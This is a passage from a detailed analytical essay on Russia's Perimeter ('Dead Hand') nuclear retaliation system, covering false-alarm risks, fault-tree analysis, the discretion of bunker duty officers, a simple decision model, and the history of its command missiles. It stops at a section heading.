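Thompson raised a similar worry with Yarynich, asking what would happen if a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut together looked like a war. Yarynich dismissed it because a person would still have to act. The question is still a useful test of the sensors, because some of these accidents can cause others. In March 2011 an earthquake off Japan and the tsunami that followed cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. A similar disaster near Moscow could shake seismic sensors, raise radiation readings and bring down communications. It would not produce the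 double flash, so a system that also required the flash would not register an attack.

Checks in real warning systems have also failed because of a shared cause. By Podvig's account, the false alarm of January 1978 began when the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East put his combat computer into training mode to show a visiting Party official how it worked, and did not tell his superiors. Every higher command centre received a warning of a missile attack from China, all from that one computer. The early-warning army's command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact.

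Barrett describes a similar weakness in the American system. The United States and Russia both compare satellite data with radar data, which screens out errors that affect only one kind of sensor. This did not prevent a false warning of incoming missiles in 1980, because the warning came from a faulty computer chip at the North American air defence command, outside both sensor systems. If Perimeter combines its readings in a single device, a fault in that device could likewise make all the sensors appear to agree.

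### The RAND fault tree

Barrett examined how Perimeter could cause a nuclear war by mistake with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to the events that would have to produce it. The unwanted event here is a Russian launch at the United States after a false indication from Perimeter. It requires all of the following:

- Russian leaders believe they are in a crisis or a conventional war with the United States, and they activate Perimeter.
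- A working Perimeter system exists.
- The system registers false signs of an American nuclear attack. This in turn needs two things close together in time:
  - an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow, from either a meteoroid or a terrorist's nuclear bomb, with effects that resemble an American attack;
  - a loss of nuclear command communications, through cyberterrorism, crime or a technical accident.
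- The operator lets the launch proceed.

Barrett's tree shows possible routes to a launch but assigns no probabilities to the branches. The requirement that a working system exist reflects disagreement among Western analysts, when he wrote, about how much of Perimeter the Soviet Union had deployed.

He also illustrates the tree with a hypothetical scenario. Russian leaders activate the system during a standoff with NATO, while heavy traffic and apparent cyberattacks disrupt its communication channels. Two days later, terrorists explode a nuclear weapon near Washington and, two minutes later, another in the Moscow region. The Moscow blast sets off the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters, along with ordinary radio and television. The official in the bunker has felt the explosion but has heard nothing about Washington. The console shows that every condition has been met, and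 the official has an hour to launch, with no further information.

The story is more worrying than the tree diagram because the blast that triggers the sensors also cuts communications. In the diagram, a cyberattack, a crime or a technical fault cuts communications, and would have to coincide with the sensors being triggered. Multiplying the probabilities of the diagram's branches as if they were independent would therefore underestimate the risk.

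The tree also omits some causes that Barrett discusses elsewhere in the paper. One is an attack by a third country such as China, which he thinks could be particularly dangerous because it would probably combine explosions with attacks on communications. The diagram also has no branch for an accident with one of Russia's own warheads, or for a conventional strike that cuts the links.

Barrett's assumptions about automation are not entirely consistent. He calls the system "automated" and uses the name Dead Hand for all of it, but also writes that a human operator makes the final decision. In the tree, the operator lets a launch proceed, which sounds more like a veto. If the operator were dead or had fled, a system with only a veto would still launch, but one that needed someone to press a button would not. Yarynich's use of the word "can" supports the reading in which someone must press a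 button. Blair, writing in 1993, described a more automatic system, in which a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and machines did the rest. Podvig considers the crew's degree of autonomy unknown.

Barrett argues that Perimeter's sensors, to be reliable, would need to distinguish an American attack from a Chinese one, a terrorist bomb or a meteorite. Careful measurement might rule out a meteorite. But local readings of light, pressure and ground motion do not show which country fired a weapon, so the system would need other evidence, such as radar tracks of the incoming missiles. Barrett doubts that even this would be enough, because Russian decision-makers might blame the United States for a nuclear explosion without any sign of a missile.

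He also asks that the system be almost immune to tampering and that only the leadership be able to switch it on. A closed network gives only partial protection. In 2008 a foreign intelligence agency got into classified American military systems through an infected flash drive plugged into a laptop.

He places most of the risk in crises, since leaders normally keep the system off. If they left it on in quiet times, the risk would never fall to zero. A crisis can also be one-sided, as he thinks the Soviet alarm over a NATO exercise in 1983 was. American leaders might then not know that the Soviets had a reason to activate the system. A false radar alarm could also lead Soviet leaders to activate Perimeter, which is another reason not to treat activation as an independent safeguard.

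### When a real attack fails the test

Each condition that guards against a mistaken handover can also prevent a handover during a real attack. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the three conditions registers correctly in 99 real attacks out of 100. All three would then register in 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97 per cent, of attacks. The system would fail to make the handover in about 3 attacks out of 100, compared with 1 if it relied on a single condition.

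In Thompson's account, the system stands down if any link to the war room survives and no more signs of attack appear. It could therefore stand down even though the officers there were dead, because a cable and its terminal may outlast the people who used them. The Soviet command network had many backup channels, which made it less likely that every link would fail while the officers were alive, but more likely that one would still work after they had died. A good test would require a living person to reply, perhaps with a code, but it is not known whether Perimeter's did.

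The attacker could also use a weapon that the sensors cannot detect. Conventional missiles or saboteurs might kill the leaders without a nuclear explosion, so contact with the leadership would be lost but the explosion condition would not be met. A nuclear burst at high altitude could damage communications over a wide area while producing little shaking or pressure on the ground. If the sensors then detected nothing, the officers in the bunker would have no authority to launch, even though the attack had begun.

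The waiting time creates a problem if the missiles in an attack arrive at different times. If Pershing IIs and long-range American missiles were launched at the same moment, the flight times in the earlier timeline mean the Pershings would explode after 8 minutes and the others after about 30. If one link to the General Staff survived the first explosions, a 15-minute wait would end at minute 23, and the system would stand down about seven minutes before the larger strike. If that strike killed the leaders, they would have no chance to switch the system on again. Counting radar tracks as further signs of attack would close this gap, but Thompson mentions only sensors that detect explosions.

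An hour's wait would cover the interval between the two strikes, but it would also leave more time for an accident to look like an attack. After a single accidental explosion, a damaged exchange might run on its batteries for half an hour and then fail. Perimeter would already have stood down by then if it waited only 15 minutes, but if it waited an hour, it would pass launch authority to the bunker because the line was dead.

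## What the duty officers in the bunker decide

By most accounts, once Perimeter has passed launch authority to the bunker, no missiles are launched until someone there acts. In a 2009 interview with Daily Kos, David Hoffman described the crew as three or four duty officers in a concrete globe, deep under a small town outside Moscow. They work from a checklist of the three conditions for the handover: the system is on, the lines to Moscow are dead, and there are signs of nuclear strikes. If all three are met, the officers are "empowered", in Hoffman's word, to fire the command missiles.

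Colonel Valery Yarynich is probably the source for much of this. Hoffman's obituary of him in West Hawaii Today (2012) says he visited Perimeter's spherical bunkers in the early 1980s. In 1984 he got the job of perfecting the system, which was partly automatic and having problems, and it went on combat duty in 1985. He therefore knew the bunkers and the equipment, but Hoffman does not say that he ever stood a watch there.

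### Rank and isolation

In *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, a book review for The Independent, Hirst (2011) quotes Hoffman's description of the crew as "relatively junior duty officers". According to Thompson, the person on duty might be a minister sent in during the crisis or a 25-year-old fresh from a military academy. In a radio interview that KPBS carried, Thompson mentioned only "some junior official in a bunker".

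The minister is plausible, because leaders could shelter in the protected station near Moscow in a crisis. A 25-year-old seems less likely. According to Meduza's *This was Russia today* (2025), which summarises an investigation by the Dossier Center, the unit that carries the president's briefcase includes dozens of colonels, and many of its officers used to work in the rocket forces' underground command posts near Moscow. It would be odd for Russia to assign colonels to look after this terminal but leave the last launch decision to a lieutenant. This is weak evidence, though, because it concerns a different unit and a later period.

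Rank also affects what the crew knows. A minister who had left the Kremlin an hour earlier would know what the crisis was about, and perhaps whether the leaders wanted revenge for a single bomb, while a junior officer might know only what the console showed.

Hirst also quotes Hoffman on the crew's isolation. There would be "no communications with the outside world, no negotiating", and no way to recall the command missiles after launch. The rules cause some of this isolation, since the officers take over when they have the least chance of learning what has happened.

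The duty officers have a reason to wait, since they cannot undo a launch but can still launch after an hour's delay. Waiting is also risky, because another wave of warheads could destroy the bunker, the command missiles or the silos.

### Permission or instruction

The crew's written instructions are not public, so the argument about their discretion depends on the meaning of a few verbs. When Yarynich told Thompson that the people in the facility "can" launch, he seems to have meant that they may also refuse, because he was answering Thompson's worry about a run of accidents and his answer would not be reassuring if they had to launch. But "can" could also mean only that their equipment would now work.

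Hoffman's word "empowered" also suggests that the officers had a choice, and in the obituary he writes of a decision "about whether to launch". Hirst, summarizing Hoffman's book in a review, writes that under certain conditions the officers "would press the button". This wording turns a permission into a prediction, and someone who read only the review would think the officers were certain to launch under those conditions.

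Podvig describes the leaders' preliminary command as authority to retaliate, not an order. An officer might still take it to mean that the leaders wanted retaliation, particularly if he believed they were dead and could not clarify the command.

Yarynich praised Perimeter for spreading responsibility: "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." Spreading it also makes it easier for everyone to launch. The leaders can switch the system on believing that the crew will make the real decision, and the crew can launch believing that the leaders already made it.

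### Blair's "mechanical procedures"

In 1993, Blair described a much smaller role for the crew. In his account, the small team only carries out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest of the apparatus is "totally automated".

| Account | People in the last step | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman | Three or four duty officers | Go through a checklist and decide |
| Thompson, citing Yarynich | Whoever is on duty | Decide whether to launch |
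| Blair | A small team | Carry out mechanical procedures |
| *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* | The central or a reserve command centre | Order the launch of the command missiles |
| Meduza, citing the Dossier Center | Surviving missile and submarine crews | Carry out the strike on the order they receive |

Meduza's short summary does not mention anyone in the bunker, which is weak evidence that nobody is there. It does include a later human step, in which crews fire the missiles. Blair thought the order could bypass those crews.

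Blair's and Hoffman's accounts may differ because they describe different designs. Yarynich told Thompson that before 1985 Soviet designers drew up several systems that would counterattack with no human involvement, and that the high command rejected them all. But Blair's account includes a team, so he does not seem to have mistaken one of those designs for the system in service.

The dates do not explain the gap between Blair's and Yarynich's accounts either. Blair based his description on an exercise in November 1984, and the crew's role could have changed before Perimeter went on combat duty the next year, but he wrote that the exercise showed how the system still worked in 1993. Yarynich was working on Perimeter in 1984, so the two men were describing nearly the same equipment.

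According to Hoffman's obituary of Yarynich, Yarynich also cautiously gave Blair key details about Perimeter in the early 1990s. Blair had other Russian informants, and American officials corroborated parts of what they told him. The Americans had tracked the exercise, but tracking could show only that two missiles flew 40 minutes apart. The flights would have looked the same whether an officer had chosen to launch or had merely followed a procedure. An exercise would also reveal little about discretion, since a crew that knows it is in a test has little reason to refuse.

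The likeliest explanation is that both descriptions refer to the same crew. "Mechanical procedures" refers to the officers' physical actions and "can" to what they are free to do, so both could be true of an officer who turns a key. Blair's past as a Minuteman launch officer may have influenced his wording, because that job is to check that an order is valid and then carry it out. By 2007 he was describing Perimeter as "semi-automatic".

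On either reading, the launch stops if nobody carries out the last step. The dispute is over whether officers who are alive and at their posts may decline to carry it out. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* is closer to Yarynich's reading, because it describes a command centre launching the command missiles by "a human order". But it drew on both Yarynich and Blair, so it does little to settle the dispute.

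### Whether officers would refuse

Thompson objected to Yarynich that officers who are free to refuse may never do so. The person in the bunker is a soldier, cut off underground, with every sign that an enemy has just destroyed his country and everyone he knows. Timers are running, and he has a checklist that he was trained to follow. Thompson asked whether every officer would simply launch, and what Yarynich himself would do if he were alone there.

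"I cannot say if I would push the button," Yarynich replied.

Yarynich's answer is limited evidence about a duty officer of the 1980s. He was 72, and over the years he had come to doubt the wisdom of keeping missiles ready for instant launch. The rocket forces would hardly have looked for such doubts when they chose a crew. He also told Thompson that he was not sure about the current equipment, and that the button might by then be a key or some other secure switch. Still, if a man who had helped perfect the system could not predict his own behaviour, his commanders could not have been certain of anyone else's. Danilevich similarly worried about finding someone to press the button at all.

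There seems to be no published experiment on whether missile crews would obey in these circumstances. The closest is the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s, which one division obeyed out of about thirty command centres, or about 3 per cent if each centre counts as one trial. It would be wrong to expect the same restraint from Perimeter's crew, because in the mid-1970s there was no war to make the order believable, the crews could presumably ask their superiors about it, and an alert is easy to reverse.

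In Breaking Defense (2017), the arms control advocate Joseph Cirincione made a similar distinction about American officers. He argued that they might find legal grounds to refuse if a president ordered a nuclear first strike out of the blue, but would obey and launch in the heat of a crisis. This is one man's opinion about presidential authority, but it fits the Soviet case. Officers may question an order they have good reason to think is a mistake, but Perimeter's crew would have much less reason to suspect one, because it would take over only in a crisis, with sensors indicating explosions.

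The comparison is imperfect because Cirincione's officers would have a living president giving them an order, whereas Perimeter's crew would have only an authorisation from leaders who no longer answered. Some officers might find it easier to hold back without a superior ordering them to launch, while others might feel bound to carry out what they took to be the leaders' last wish.

Psychologists have studied a related problem, automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reviews research finding that the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, grows as the stakes of a decision rise. The paper also reports a preregistered identification experiment on a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Some participants received help from a human and others from an AI, described as either highly competent or less so.

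People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how the helper's competence was described also made a difference.

Applying this to the bunker takes some care, because the participants were ordinary adults who knew that no missiles would fly, and Perimeter's sensors and relays are not AI. Even so, a duty crew would have a hard task and equipment that its superiors presumably described as reliable. Officers trained to operate a console might also know much less than the engineers about how its sensors fail. All of this would make the crew more likely to trust the machine, while the enormous stakes would make it more cautious, and the experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

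### A simple model of the human check

A small model helps to show when a crew is useful. All its numbers are invented. Let a be the chance that the crew launches after a real attack, and b the chance that it launches after a false signal. A fully automatic trigger has a = b = 1. Let p be the share of handovers that follow a real attack, R the value that planners place on retaliating, and M the harm of a mistaken launch. On average, each handover is then worth

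p × a × R − (1 − p) × b × M

A crew that cannot tell a real attack from a false signal launches equally often in both cases. If x stands for that common chance, the expression becomes

x × [p × R − (1 − p) × M]

When the bracket is positive, planners do best with x = 1, which a machine can do without a crew. When it is negative, they do best with x = 0 and would be better off without the system. A crew with any x in between never beats both alternatives, so a crew is useful only if a is greater than b. If real and false handovers are equally common and R equals M, each handover is worth (a − b) × R / 2.

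This calculation leaves out deterrence because it starts after the crew has received launch authority. A 50 per cent chance of retaliation might deter an enemy nearly as well as certainty, and a crew that launched half the time would make half as many mistaken launches as one that always launched. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so American planners could hardly have taken doubts about its crew into account.

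Suppose first that the officers have only Hoffman's checklist. All three answers are already yes, because the same conditions produced the handover. The answers would be the same after a real attack or an accidental explosion that cut the lines. If the officers launch 90 times out of 100, then a = b = 0.9 and the gap is zero. A more reluctant crew might launch 30 times out of 100, which would lower both a and b to 0.3 and leave the gap at zero.

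Now suppose one officer decides, and he also receives a radar report over a line that survived the explosion. Radar shows incoming missiles in 95 out of 100 real attacks and in 5 out of 100 false signals. He launches with a probability of 0.9 if the radar shows missiles and 0.1 if it does not.

a = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

b = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

The gap is now 0.72. If real and false handovers are equally common, an officer with only the checklist has a 50 per cent chance of facing a real attack. If he also has the report and it shows missiles, he can be 95 per cent sure that the attack is real. He can be equally sure that the signal is false if the report shows none.

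Thompson describes one person at the button and Hoffman describes several officers, but neither explains how a crew would settle a disagreement. The next table shows how much the voting rule matters, using the same figures and assuming that three officers decide independently after seeing the report.

| Arrangement | Launches per 100 real attacks | Launches per 100 false signals |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | 100 | 100 |
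| One officer with the checklist only | 90 | 90 |
| One officer with a radar report | 86 | 14 |
| Radar report, two of three must agree | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Radar report, all three must agree | 69.3 | 3.7 |

A majority vote widens the gap to 85 points. Requiring all three to agree narrows it to about 66, but that may be the better choice for planners who think a mistaken launch is much worse than a missed retaliation. If they count a mistaken launch as ten times worse, a single officer with a radar report is worse than having no system, because 10 × 14 is more than 86. Officers in one room would influence each other, so the benefit of voting would be smaller.

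Selecting and training officers cannot replace the radar report. Planners can raise a, the chance that the crew launches after a real attack, by choosing obedient officers and drilling them. But if those officers have no extra information, b, the chance that they launch after a false alarm, rises by the same amount. Choosing skeptical officers lowers both. To widen the gap between a and b, the crew needs evidence that differs between a real attack and a false alarm.

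Radar is only one possible source of evidence, and it might miss the decapitation strike that Soviet leaders feared. Danilevich said Soviet air defences were not designed to detect Pershing missiles, so a crew that waited for radar confirmation might hold back after a real strike.

A count of the explosions might be easier to provide and more useful. A massive American attack would produce many explosions across the country, while an accident would probably produce one. The officers could tell those cases apart if the console showed how many explosions the sensors had detected, and where, rather than only that the condition had been met. A small attack aimed only at the leadership would still be hard to distinguish from an accident.

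The officers might also be able to check the sensors against what they felt in the bunker. If the sensors registered a nuclear explosion nearby but the floor had not moved, the crew could suspect a fault. This check would catch some broken instruments, but it would not reveal who had set off a real bomb.

### What a real decision would require

The duty officers have a real decision to make only if they have information, enough time to use it, freedom to refuse, and superiors who tolerate not launching as the default. The evidence that Perimeter's officers had these is uneven.

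None of the accounts mentions the crew having any information beyond the conditions that triggered the handover. The officers may well have had more, such as data from the early-warning system or a link to another command post. Stanislav Petrov, who judged a satellite alarm in 1983 to be false, could at least report his doubts to superiors by telephone.

It is unknown whether the crew had enough time to decide. Thompson describes a wait of 15 minutes to an hour, but it comes before the handover. The ticking timers he mentions are part of his own objection, and he doesn't attribute them to Yarynich. Barrett gives his official an hour, but in an invented scenario. In principle, a crew retaliating after an attack could take longer than leaders who had to decide before the first warhead landed. But nobody has said whether the bunker's authority expires, or how long its links to the command missiles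 would last after an attack.

Some evidence suggests that the duty officers were free to refuse, but nearly all of it comes from Yarynich. Hoffman and Thompson both relied on him, so their agreement adds little. He had good access to the system, but he was proud of it and was defending its safety to a sceptical journalist when he underlined the word "can". Blair's description is the main evidence against his account, though it also fits a crew that had the right to refuse and expected never to use it.

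There is better evidence that doing nothing meant not launching. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* concludes that "by all indications" the Soviet Union never deployed the version that would have launched unless someone sent a stop order. Yarynich and Blair both describe a system that required a human act before a launch. Officers who froze, argued or died would therefore have prevented a launch without defying anybody. The developer who now says that the modernised system can proceed without a final human decision is describing a different default.

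No published rule covers whether superiors would have tolerated a refusal. After a real attack, an officer who held back might have had no surviving superior to answer to. After a false signal, he would have been right to hold back, but once communications were restored he might have had to explain to the General Staff why he ignored a checklist with three "yes" answers.

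## How command missiles carry the order to surviving forces

If the duty officers decide to launch, their order still has to reach missiles thousands of kilometres away, after an attack that has probably destroyed most of the cables and radio masts in between. Perimeter sends the order by command missile, a rocket that carries a radio transmitter instead of a bomb. Blair described the route in 1993:

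1. Equipment at a radio station near Moscow forms a launch order that includes the unlock codes.
2. A buried low-frequency antenna nearby transmits the order to sites as far as 600 miles away.
3. Command missiles at those sites, in silos or on mobile launchers, record the order and fire themselves.
4. They fly over all the missile fields, broadcasting the order, in a flight of about 30 minutes.
5. Nuclear missiles on the ground receive the order and launch.

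By most other accounts, the officers in the bunker have to act before any command missile takes off.

The rock that protects a bunker's crew also weakens radio signals. Yarynich worked on this problem the year before he took on Perimeter. According to Hoffman's obituary of him in West Hawaii Today, construction crews were blasting a command post for the rocket forces out of a mountain, under the code name Grot ("grotto"), and Yarynich proved that a radio signal could get out through the rock. Low frequencies suit this job because their long waves lose less strength in soil and rock than short waves do, and they follow the curve of the Earth. They carry little information, but a launch order can be a short string of codes.

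### Why a rocket

A buried antenna loses much of its power to the ground, so it would have trouble reaching every silo in a country eleven time zones wide. With command missiles, it only has to reach a few receivers, and the missiles then transmit the order to the other forces from above.

The designers also worried about jamming. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*, an unsigned article on a military website (not the American army's journal of the same name), explains that both sides had become good at disrupting each other's command links. An enemy could jam or bomb a ground transmitter in advance, whereas a command missile sits in its silo and transmits nothing until it is needed.

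The command missile can transmit to distant forces because it flies so high. A transmitter on a 300-metre mast has a line of sight of about 60 kilometres. The same article puts the top of the missile's trajectory at 4,000 metres, which must be a slip for 4,000 kilometres, because a rocket that peaked at 4,000 metres could not coast the 4,500 kilometres the article gives as its range. At a height of 4,000 kilometres, the line of sight extends about 5,800 kilometres in every direction, which is enough to cover the whole Soviet Union from above the Urals.

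Those two figures also imply a flight of about 48 minutes, if one ignores the few minutes under power. That is longer than Blair's 30 minutes, but it fits *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, which gives 20 to 50 minutes of continuous broadcasting. Repeating the order gives a receiver that misses the first transmission amid the explosions a chance to pick up a later one.

Aircraft and satellites can relay orders too, and the Soviet network used both. But an aircraft has to be in the air when the attack comes, and a satellite follows an orbit that the enemy can predict. (The United States also built a rocket relay, the Emergency Rocket Communications System.)

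A command missile delivers an order more slowly than the ordinary network, which Korobushin said could do so in 13 seconds. The missile must climb for minutes before distant silos are in its line of sight. This makes it poorly suited to launching under attack, but the delay matters less when retaliating after the attack has landed.

### The first command missile

The Yuzhnoye design bureau in Dnepropetrovsk, in Soviet Ukraine, built the command missile, known as the 15A11. Military Review has the most detailed history of the missile, but the article gets Yarynich's first name wrong, dates the system's introduction to both 1983 and 1985, and puts the signing of the START I arms treaty in 1995, four years late. Its account of the rocket is more trustworthy because it is more specific and agrees better with other sources.

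Yuzhnoye first planned to adapt the MR UR-100 missile but switched to an improved version, the MR UR-100U, which NATO counted as a type of SS-17. Missilery.info's *15P016 strategic missile system (MR-UR-100UTTH) with 15A16 missile* lists the base missile's launch weight as 71.1 tonnes and its length as 22.15 metres. In place of warheads, the 15A11 command missile carried a radio head that had to keep a constant orientation in flight. The missile's aiming system was supposed to retain its bearing even after a nuclear explosion had shaken the silo. Engineers tested the equipment against nuclear effects in laboratories at Kharkov and Arzamas and at the Novaya Zemlya test site.

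| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 1974 | The government orders a command missile | Military Review |
| December 1975 | Preliminary design | Military Review |
| October 1977 to September 1979 | Flight tests of the base missile | Missilery.info |
| 26 December 1979 | First successful flight of the command missile, with a stand-in for the transmitter | Military Review |
| March 1982 | Work on the rocket ends | Military Review |
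| 13 November 1984 | Exercise with a command missile and an SS-18 | Blair |
| January 1985 | The system goes on combat duty | Military Review |
| 1986 | Introduction into the rocket forces | Defence ministry website, cited by Ryabikhin |

Vitalii Kataev, the Central Committee adviser, said in 1993 that the system was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s. He may have been using the word more loosely than "combat duty", the formal status dated to January 1985. The rocket had flown by the end of 1979 and its developers had finished with it by March 1982, so an official who dealt with the defence industry might well have called it operational from then on. If so, it worked badly, since the rocket forces assigned Yarynich to fix it in 1984.

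Korobushin's date is harder to explain. He told Hines and colleagues that in 1977 "we developed" a system that could order missile launches, and he compared it favourably with American airborne command posts. The base missile only began flight tests in October of that year, so if he was talking about Perimeter, he can only have meant a design. The ministry's date of 1986 might mark when enough launchers had receivers, but this is a guess.

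### How well the silos protected it

Korobushin also said that the command missiles' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with just over 100 for ordinary Soviet silos. (He said the rockets went into orbit as well, which cannot be right if they came down within the hour.)

The extra strength buys less than the figures suggest. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives a rule of thumb for how close a warhead must land to destroy a silo that can withstand 100 atmospheres, which is nearly the same as 100 kilograms per square centimetre:

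distance in kilometres = 0.4 × cube root of the yield in megatons

A one-megaton warhead would destroy an ordinary silo if it landed within 400 metres. A command missile's silo is 2.4 times as strong, but this only reduces the distance to about 300 metres, because peak pressure near an explosion falls roughly with the cube of the distance. If half of an attacker's warheads land within 200 metres of their targets, one warhead would have about a 94% chance of destroying an ordinary silo and about a 79% chance of destroying a command missile's silo.

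Having several command missiles helps more. With three in separate silos and one warhead aimed at each, at least one would survive about half the time. Korobushin spoke of "several" rockets. Having more than one also guarded against malfunction, since Missilery.info gives the base missile a flight reliability of 0.96, so about one in 25 would fail even without an attack. Blair wrote that the command missiles sat in SS-17 silos, where an attacker might not have been able to tell them from nuclear missiles.

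### The exercise of 13 November 1984

The best evidence that the relay worked comes from an exercise in which American intelligence tracked two missiles 40 minutes apart. American intelligence did not understand at the time what it was seeing, but Blair later reconstructed the sequence.

The General Staff began the test from a simulated war room in Leningrad by sending the "fail deadly" message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station then transmitted a launch order to a command missile at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The command missile flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space. One SS-18 left its silo and flew to the test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

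Blair identified the command missile as a modified SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile. According to Military Review, it was a 15A11. Both kinds existed, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, which lists modified SS-20s and SS-17s among Perimeter's earlier command missiles.

The 40-minute gap between the launches may help identify the command missile. If it flew for 30 minutes, as Blair wrote, it came down ten minutes before the SS-18 took off. The receiver might have stored the order, or the organisers might have built in a delay. But a 15A11 on the 48-minute trajectory would still have been broadcasting when the SS-18 took off. An SS-20, with its usual range of about 5,000 kilometres, would have stayed aloft for only about 31 minutes even if fired almost straight up, unless its load was much lighter than normal.

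The launch site points the other way, since the Soviet military tested the SS-20 at Kapustin Yar. The identity of the rocket remains open.

Whichever rocket flew in the exercise, a radio order from space launched a real missile from a silo. That shows less than Blair's phrase "doomsday machine" implies. Blair does not say whether the exercise involved the sensors. One SS-18 at a test site is also easier to reach by radio than the roughly 1,400 long-range missiles the Soviet Union then had, which were spread over several republics and, in a war, could have had nuclear explosions around some of them.

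### Launch without local crews

An order sent down the normal chain passes through many officers. Ryabikhin says almost 6,000 officers are on duty at the rocket forces' combat posts. Crews at posts like these recognised the error when the mistaken alert order went out in the mid-1970s. A crew that refused to launch could hold back only its own missiles, but a false order could have started a full-scale attack only if a great many crews had obeyed it.

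Command missiles can bypass all of them. Military Review describes receivers at the command posts of missile divisions and regiments, and extra antennas and receivers on the launchers. A direct connection to the launch equipment would let the missiles launch even if everyone at the site had died. Blair and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* agree that missiles in silos could launch without their regimental crews.

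It is less certain whether mobile missiles would also fire automatically. Blair wrote that they would, while *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* mentions only silos. A launcher parked and ready to fire could perhaps fire automatically, but the crew of one on a forest road would first need to stop and raise the missile. Blair also limited automatic firing to the "modern classes" of land-based missile, so older ones may have lacked the equipment.

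*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says that submarines and bombers could probably pick up the broadcast, either directly or through relay stations. Both would still depend on their crews to carry out the order. A bomber needs a crew to fly it, and none of the accounts describes a submarine firing by remote control.

Ryabikhin writes in his essay that a new generation of the ordinary command system, due after 2016, would send orders directly to launchers, and that "such operation" is impossible with the older R-36 and UR-100 missiles. This seems to conflict with the 1984 exercise, because the SS-18 used in it was an R-36. He may have meant only that the older missiles could not be given a target in flight, which is another feature of the new system. Or Perimeter's separate receivers may have allowed the older missiles to receive direct orders that the ordinary network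 could not deliver.

Whether mobile missiles can fire by themselves makes a large difference today. On Russian strategic nuclear forces (2026), Podvig counts 112 long-range missiles in silos and 198 on mobile launchers. He estimates that the silo missiles carry 192 warheads and the mobile ones 738, based on assumptions about how many warheads each type carries, some of which he calls arbitrary. The duty officers' order is therefore enough to launch about a fifth of the land-based warheads if only the silo missiles can fire by themselves, and nearly all of them if Blair was right about the mobile launchers.

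The officers in the bunker are the last people who can stop the launch of missiles that need no crew. Once the command missiles have launched, these missiles can be fired without the consent of anyone at the silos. A surviving crew that thought the order was a mistake might try to disconnect its receiver, but no published account establishes whether the equipment allows this. Submarine and bomber crews could still refuse, but by then the land-based missiles would be in flight and the enemy would have good reason to retaliate.

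### The hardware since 1991

Russia has replaced the command missiles several times, usually with a modified version of whichever nuclear missile was then in production.

| Command missile | Base missile | Launcher | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15A11 | MR UR-100U (SS-17) | Silo | January 1985 to June 1995 |
| Gorn | Pioneer (SS-20) | Mobile | 1980s, dates uncertain |
| Perimeter-RTs | Topol (SS-25) | Mobile | From December 1990 |
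| Sirena | Topol (SS-25) | Mobile | Until about 2022 |
| Sirena-M | Yars (SS-27 Mod 2) | Mobile | From about 2022 |

Perimeter-RTs and Sirena may be two names for the same equipment, since both use the Topol and belong to the missile division at Yur'ya, north-east of Moscow. The site is about 850 kilometres from the radio bunker at Chekhov, within the 600-mile (970-kilometre) range that Blair gave for the low-frequency link.

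Moving the command missiles from silos to trucks changed how they survive an attack. A silo can't move, so it becomes more vulnerable as enemy missiles become more accurate. A truck has almost no protection against blast, but it can hide if it leaves its base before the attack.

There was little official information about the arrival of Sirena-M. Russian strategic nuclear forces' *Test of a Sirena-M command missile reported* (2022) inferred a flight from Plesetsk in northern Russia to Kamchatka in early June 2022, mainly from a notice that closed the airspace between 6 and 9 June. An American reconnaissance aircraft that normally watches such tests was not seen. The first test had apparently taken place a year earlier. The site expected the new missiles to enter service by 2025, but by August 2022 a satellite image showed support vehicles under nets beside the missile shelters at Yur'ya.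 Russian strategic nuclear forces' *New command missiles deployed in Yur'ya* (2022) noted that other bases had looked the same when they changed from Topol to Yars. Russian strategic nuclear forces' *Blog archive* lists no later post about command missiles up to May 2026, though tests of them are easy to miss.

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues confirm in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) that the regiment at Yur'ya now operates Sirena-M, which they believe to be a backup transmitter for launch codes. The accompanying table, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), lists only three launchers. If Russia has no other command missiles, a surprise attack that caught them at their base could destroy them all. Russia may have others that analysts have not identified, and the ordinary network has other backup channels.

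Russian officials rarely discuss the system. According to Military Review, General Karakayev confirmed in 2011 that it was on duty and said it could send the necessary signals to the launchers if Russia had to retaliate. He also called the likelihood of a nuclear strike negligible.

In 2018, as the United States prepared to leave the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the rocket forces' main staff, warned that Perimeter might become ineffective because too few Russian missiles would survive a first strike to receive the launch order. If one in twenty of the land-based missiles in Podvig's count survived, a perfect broadcast would reach about 15 missiles. Submarines at sea would be more likely to escape such a strike, but their missiles cannot launch unless the crew is willing to fire them.

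## The fully automatic design and why it was turned down

A fully automatic Perimeter would have connected the sensors directly to the command missiles, which could then launch with nobody in the bunker. This design is the Dead Hand in the strict sense. Varfolomei Korobushin and Vitalii Kataev said in the early 1990s that the Soviet Union had it. Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov said that the Soviet Union had considered and rejected it. All four had held posts from which they could have known.

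### What the four men said

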